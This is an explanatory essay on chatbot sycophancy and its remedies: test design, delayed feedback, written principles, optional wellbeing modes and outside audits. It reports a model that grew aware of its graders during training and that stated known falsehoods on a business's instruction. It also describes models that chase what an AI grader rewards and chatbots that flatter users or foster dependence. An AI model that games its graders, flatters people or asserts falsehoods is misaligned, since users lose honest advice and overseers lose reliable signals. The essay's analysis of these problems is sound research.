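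Both the investigator and the judge in the audit were Claude models. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 scored bad transcripts only 0.1 points higher out of 10 when told that Claude had written them, so favouritism is probably not a serious problem. Shared blind spots could be worse, because a Claude judge may not flag a kind of praise that Claude models treat as normal. Anthropic also acknowledges that the audit covers few very long conversations and is mostly in English.

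A good test must also catch unjustified criticism. Suppose 100 people each show a chatbot a letter, and 30 of the letters would do harm. A chatbot that objects to every letter gets a perfect score on a test that uses only harmful letters, but it also discourages the 70 people whose letters were sensible. A company that blocks releases only for flattery will end up favouring a chatbot like this, so the test must also include letters that deserve praise.

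The company must then decide what score blocks a launch. If it compares each version only with the last and allows a rise of one percentage point, five updates can raise the rate of sycophancy from 5% to 10% without any of them failing. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would also take about 8,100 test conversations with each version. A fixed ceiling, such as 5%, would prevent this gradual rise, as long as the company doesn't raise the ceiling whenever a popular model exceeds it.

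### Asking again later

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". To do this, a company could ask people a month after a conversation whether it helped, whether they regret following the advice, or whether they have made progress towards a goal. Anderson and colleagues suggest inviting users to such follow-ups. For research, they would add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

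The answers are hard to use in training because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which replies caused an outcome. Suppose Ruth gets 60 replies from the chatbot in a month, about her sister, her mother's medication and what to cook, and then reports that the month went well. If training rewards all 60 equally, a lentil soup recipe gets as much credit as the advice about the letter. The chatbot also gets credit for her sister's patience, which may have mattered more than anything it wrote.

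Delayed feedback is much easier to use when a company only wants to compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose a franker version raises the share of people who report a good outcome from 50% to 52%. An A/B test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 9,800 answers for each version. If one user in ten answers the follow-up, each version needs about 98,000 users, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's. Because the company assigns the versions at random, it doesn't have to work out which reply made the difference. Companies could therefore use delayed feedback in launch decisions well before they know how to train on it. Anderson and colleagues also recommend using it for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated it.

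Researchers have proposed three ways to train for long-term outcomes. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping a user see another person's side or supporting the user without endorsing their account. This needs no follow-up, but researchers would first have to check that the behaviour leads to better outcomes.

The second way uses a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. Each reply then earns credit for how much it changes the prediction. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for Ruth.

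| Point in the story | Predicted chance of a good outcome | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth shows the chatbot her letter | 50% | |
| The chatbot questions the second page | 62% | +12 |
| Ruth objects, and the chatbot lectures her | 58% | −4 |
| It helps her write a shorter letter | 70% | +12 |
| A month later, the sisters are sharing the visits | 100% | +30 |

The changes add up to 50 points, the final result minus the starting prediction, however many replies come in between. The model therefore can't earn more by prolonging the conversation or by raising hopes that are later disappointed. Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique, called potential-based shaping, helps distribute credit but doesn't determine what counts as a good outcome.

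It also depends on learning the real outcome. If nine users in ten never answer the follow-up, most conversations have no outcome to put in the last row. The company could use the final prediction instead, but then the model would be rewarded for whatever raises that prediction, much as it had been rewarded for pleasing the user.

The third and most expensive way is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that leave the user with less regret or greater clarity. The company then doesn't have to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but it needs to know how each conversation turned out.

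Rewarding a model for long-term satisfaction can also reward dependence. A woman who talks to a companion app every night may rate it highly after three months because it is the best part of her day, even if that is partly because she has stopped seeing her friends. A company that measures satisfaction by whether people are still subscribed would also count her as a success. People may also remain satisfied because the chatbot has persuaded them of something false. Claude's users who had adopted a false belief during a conversation still tended to rate the conversation favorably.

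Asking about goals would avoid some of these problems. If the chatbot asks Ruth at the start what she wants, she might answer that she wants to stay on speaking terms with her sister and get help with their mother. A month later, the company can ask whether she has achieved either. She chose these goals before the chatbot could influence her, and neither depends on how much she enjoys using it. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their goals, and some start with bad ones, such as humiliating a sibling. The company would also hear only from Ruth, not from her sister.

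Follow-ups also create a privacy risk, since the company has to keep a record of the quarrel to ask about it. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and say the company should collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. This protects users but makes the evidence less representative, because someone in a delusional spiral is unlikely to volunteer for a survey about it.

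### Written principles

A company can instead write principles for how its chatbot should behave and reward replies that follow them. One way is to have a second model score replies against the principles. If the principles require honesty about weak arguments, praise for Ruth's second page gets a low score even though she likes it.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, under which relying on Claude is acceptable only if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI rewards its models for following its Model Spec. Both companies use these principles alongside other methods.

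OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update in April 2025. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests of whether its models met them. A principle is also only one of the signals used in training. If user approval has a large enough weight, a model will break the rule whenever doing so increases its total reward.

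When an AI model scores a chatbot's replies, the chatbot may learn to please that model. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of a grader. By the end of training, these appeared about 5% of the time in exercises on alignment, honesty and similar qualities. A model that mentions a grader isn't necessarily trying to fool it, but Anthropic considers such awareness more worrying here than in coding exercises because it could undermine oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, whether or not the user wants it. This is one commentator's impression, but it describes the risk well. An AI judge may be harder to flatter than Ruth but may also have weaknesses that no human rater shares.

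Principles can also give way to instructions from the many businesses that build products on Claude. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a business instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. The maker of a companion app might therefore be able to get constant praise from a model whose principles discourage it, because each compliment would seem harmless.

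Company staff currently write the principles, and they may have quite different ideas from their users about how frank a friend should be. In 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" in ChatGPT's default behaviour. A vote on general rules would give them more legitimacy, and people wouldn't be voting in the middle of a quarrel. But a majority could still choose a manner that suits most people and harms a few.

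### Letting people choose

OpenAI responded to complaints about ChatGPT's manner by promising several personalities. This would let people choose a style they like, but it wouldn't set a standard of honesty.

Anderson and colleagues propose that people choose a role for the chatbot instead. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her when it matters. Each role would come with a plain description of when the chatbot will push back. With Ruth's letter, a concierge would correct the spelling, while a coach would ask her how she knows her sister's motives.

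Anderson and colleagues also argue that every provider should offer at least one widely available mode, trained and tested for long-term wellbeing, that users could turn on. In this mode, the chatbot would look for patterns across many conversations, including repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, and lost sleep. If Ruth asked every night for a week whether her sister was selfish, the chatbot could point out the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different kind of help. It would suggest outside support only if gentler steps failed. Anderson and colleagues don't test such a mode, so its benefits are still a prediction.

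Break reminders are a much smaller change. They interrupt a long session without changing what the chatbot writes, so they may help people who know they are overusing it. Most participants in the social media experiment set limits for themselves when they had the chance. But Ruth got the wrong advice within a few minutes, so a reminder after an hour would have come too late.

Changes to an app and its instructions are quicker than retraining and easier to reverse, and some people think they can do all this on their own. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for immediate approval will keep counteracting them. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since it used new instructions as a stopgap in April 2025 but still had to replace the model.

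Paternalism is the most serious objection to a wellbeing mode. People disagree about what a good life is, and a company has no obvious right to decide for them. A devout user and a secular one may want very different advice about a marriage. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the chatbot pushes back, and be able to overrule it or turn the mode off. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people. For example, a company that calls one mode "wellbeing" and the other "basic" is implying that the first is better.

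The objection is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a company that trains for approval, as is the default today, has also decided how to influence Ruth, and it has told her less about this than it would by offering a wellbeing mode. Second, frank advice leaves the decision with her. A chatbot that explains its doubts about the second page and then helps her send the letter anyway has respected her choice. It would be paternalistic if it refused to help or softened her words without telling her.

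How much a chatbot should push is also a practical question. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that people may resist heavy-handed guidance and use a product less. If the coach irritates Ruth into switching to a flattering app, it has done her no good. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this. Being nice to work with needn't mean flattery, but the statement shows how soon a company returns to what people like.

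A company should lose fewer users with an optional mode than with a franker default, because anyone who dislikes the mode can leave it off. But making it optional also limits its reach. Suppose 20% of users turn it on, but only 5% of those prone to delusional spirals do, because they don't feel they need it. Even if the mode prevented every spiral among the people who used it, 95% would still occur. Making it the default for personal conversations would protect far more people, but it would also be more paternalistic and probably draw more complaints.

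A related problem is that users can turn the mode off while they are angry. Ruth might choose the coach on a calm Sunday and switch to the concierge on the night she writes the letter. A company could delay the switch until the next morning, so that the coach stays on while she is angry. Some people would welcome this, as they welcome limits on their screen time, but the delay conflicts with the proposal that users should always be able to overrule the chatbot. The company could let users decide in advance whether they want the delay.

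A successful coach may also look like a failure in the company's figures, because people who settle their problems send fewer messages. A team with a target for daily users might then retire it. To avoid this, the company would have to judge the mode by follow-ups and exempt it from engagement targets. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, which would at least let users see whether a "wellbeing" mode was also optimised for engagement.

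### What outsiders can check

Users and researchers can see some of the promised changes for themselves, but the changes to the reward signal are mostly hidden.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will test for sycophancy before launches | Any scores it publishes, and how the released model behaves | Unpublished scores and the pass mark |
| OpenAI will block launches over bad behaviour | Almost nothing | Versions it rejected, and warnings it overruled |
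| OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | The promise itself | How it measures satisfaction, and the weight |
| OpenAI will explain each update's known limitations | Its release notes | Limitations it left out |
| OpenAI will offer several personalities | The settings in ChatGPT | Whether training rewards each one for approval |
| Anthropic trains Claude towards its constitution | The text, and how Claude behaves | How much the text counts against other signals |

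Outsiders can test how models behave without a company's help, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with 54 models. Researchers could repeat such tests after every update, using new prompts each time so that companies can't train on them in advance. A rise in flattery would then become public even if the company's own tests had missed it.

Such tests usually use a model's developer interface, so they leave out much of what a ChatGPT user experiences, including stored memories, the chosen personality and the company's own instructions. A model could pass and still flatter a user with a year of stored memories. Researchers could better reproduce ordinary use by asking volunteers to share their conversations or by building up test accounts over several months.

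Testing a chatbot's behavior would not show auditors how it was trained, and two companies could produce equally frank chatbots in very different ways. One might have removed user ratings from training, while the other kept them at a high weight and suppressed the resulting flattery with a penalty. The second chatbot would be more likely to start flattering people again after an update that weakened the penalty. To tell the two apart, auditors would need the list of reward signals and their weights, and the results of training the model with and without user ratings.
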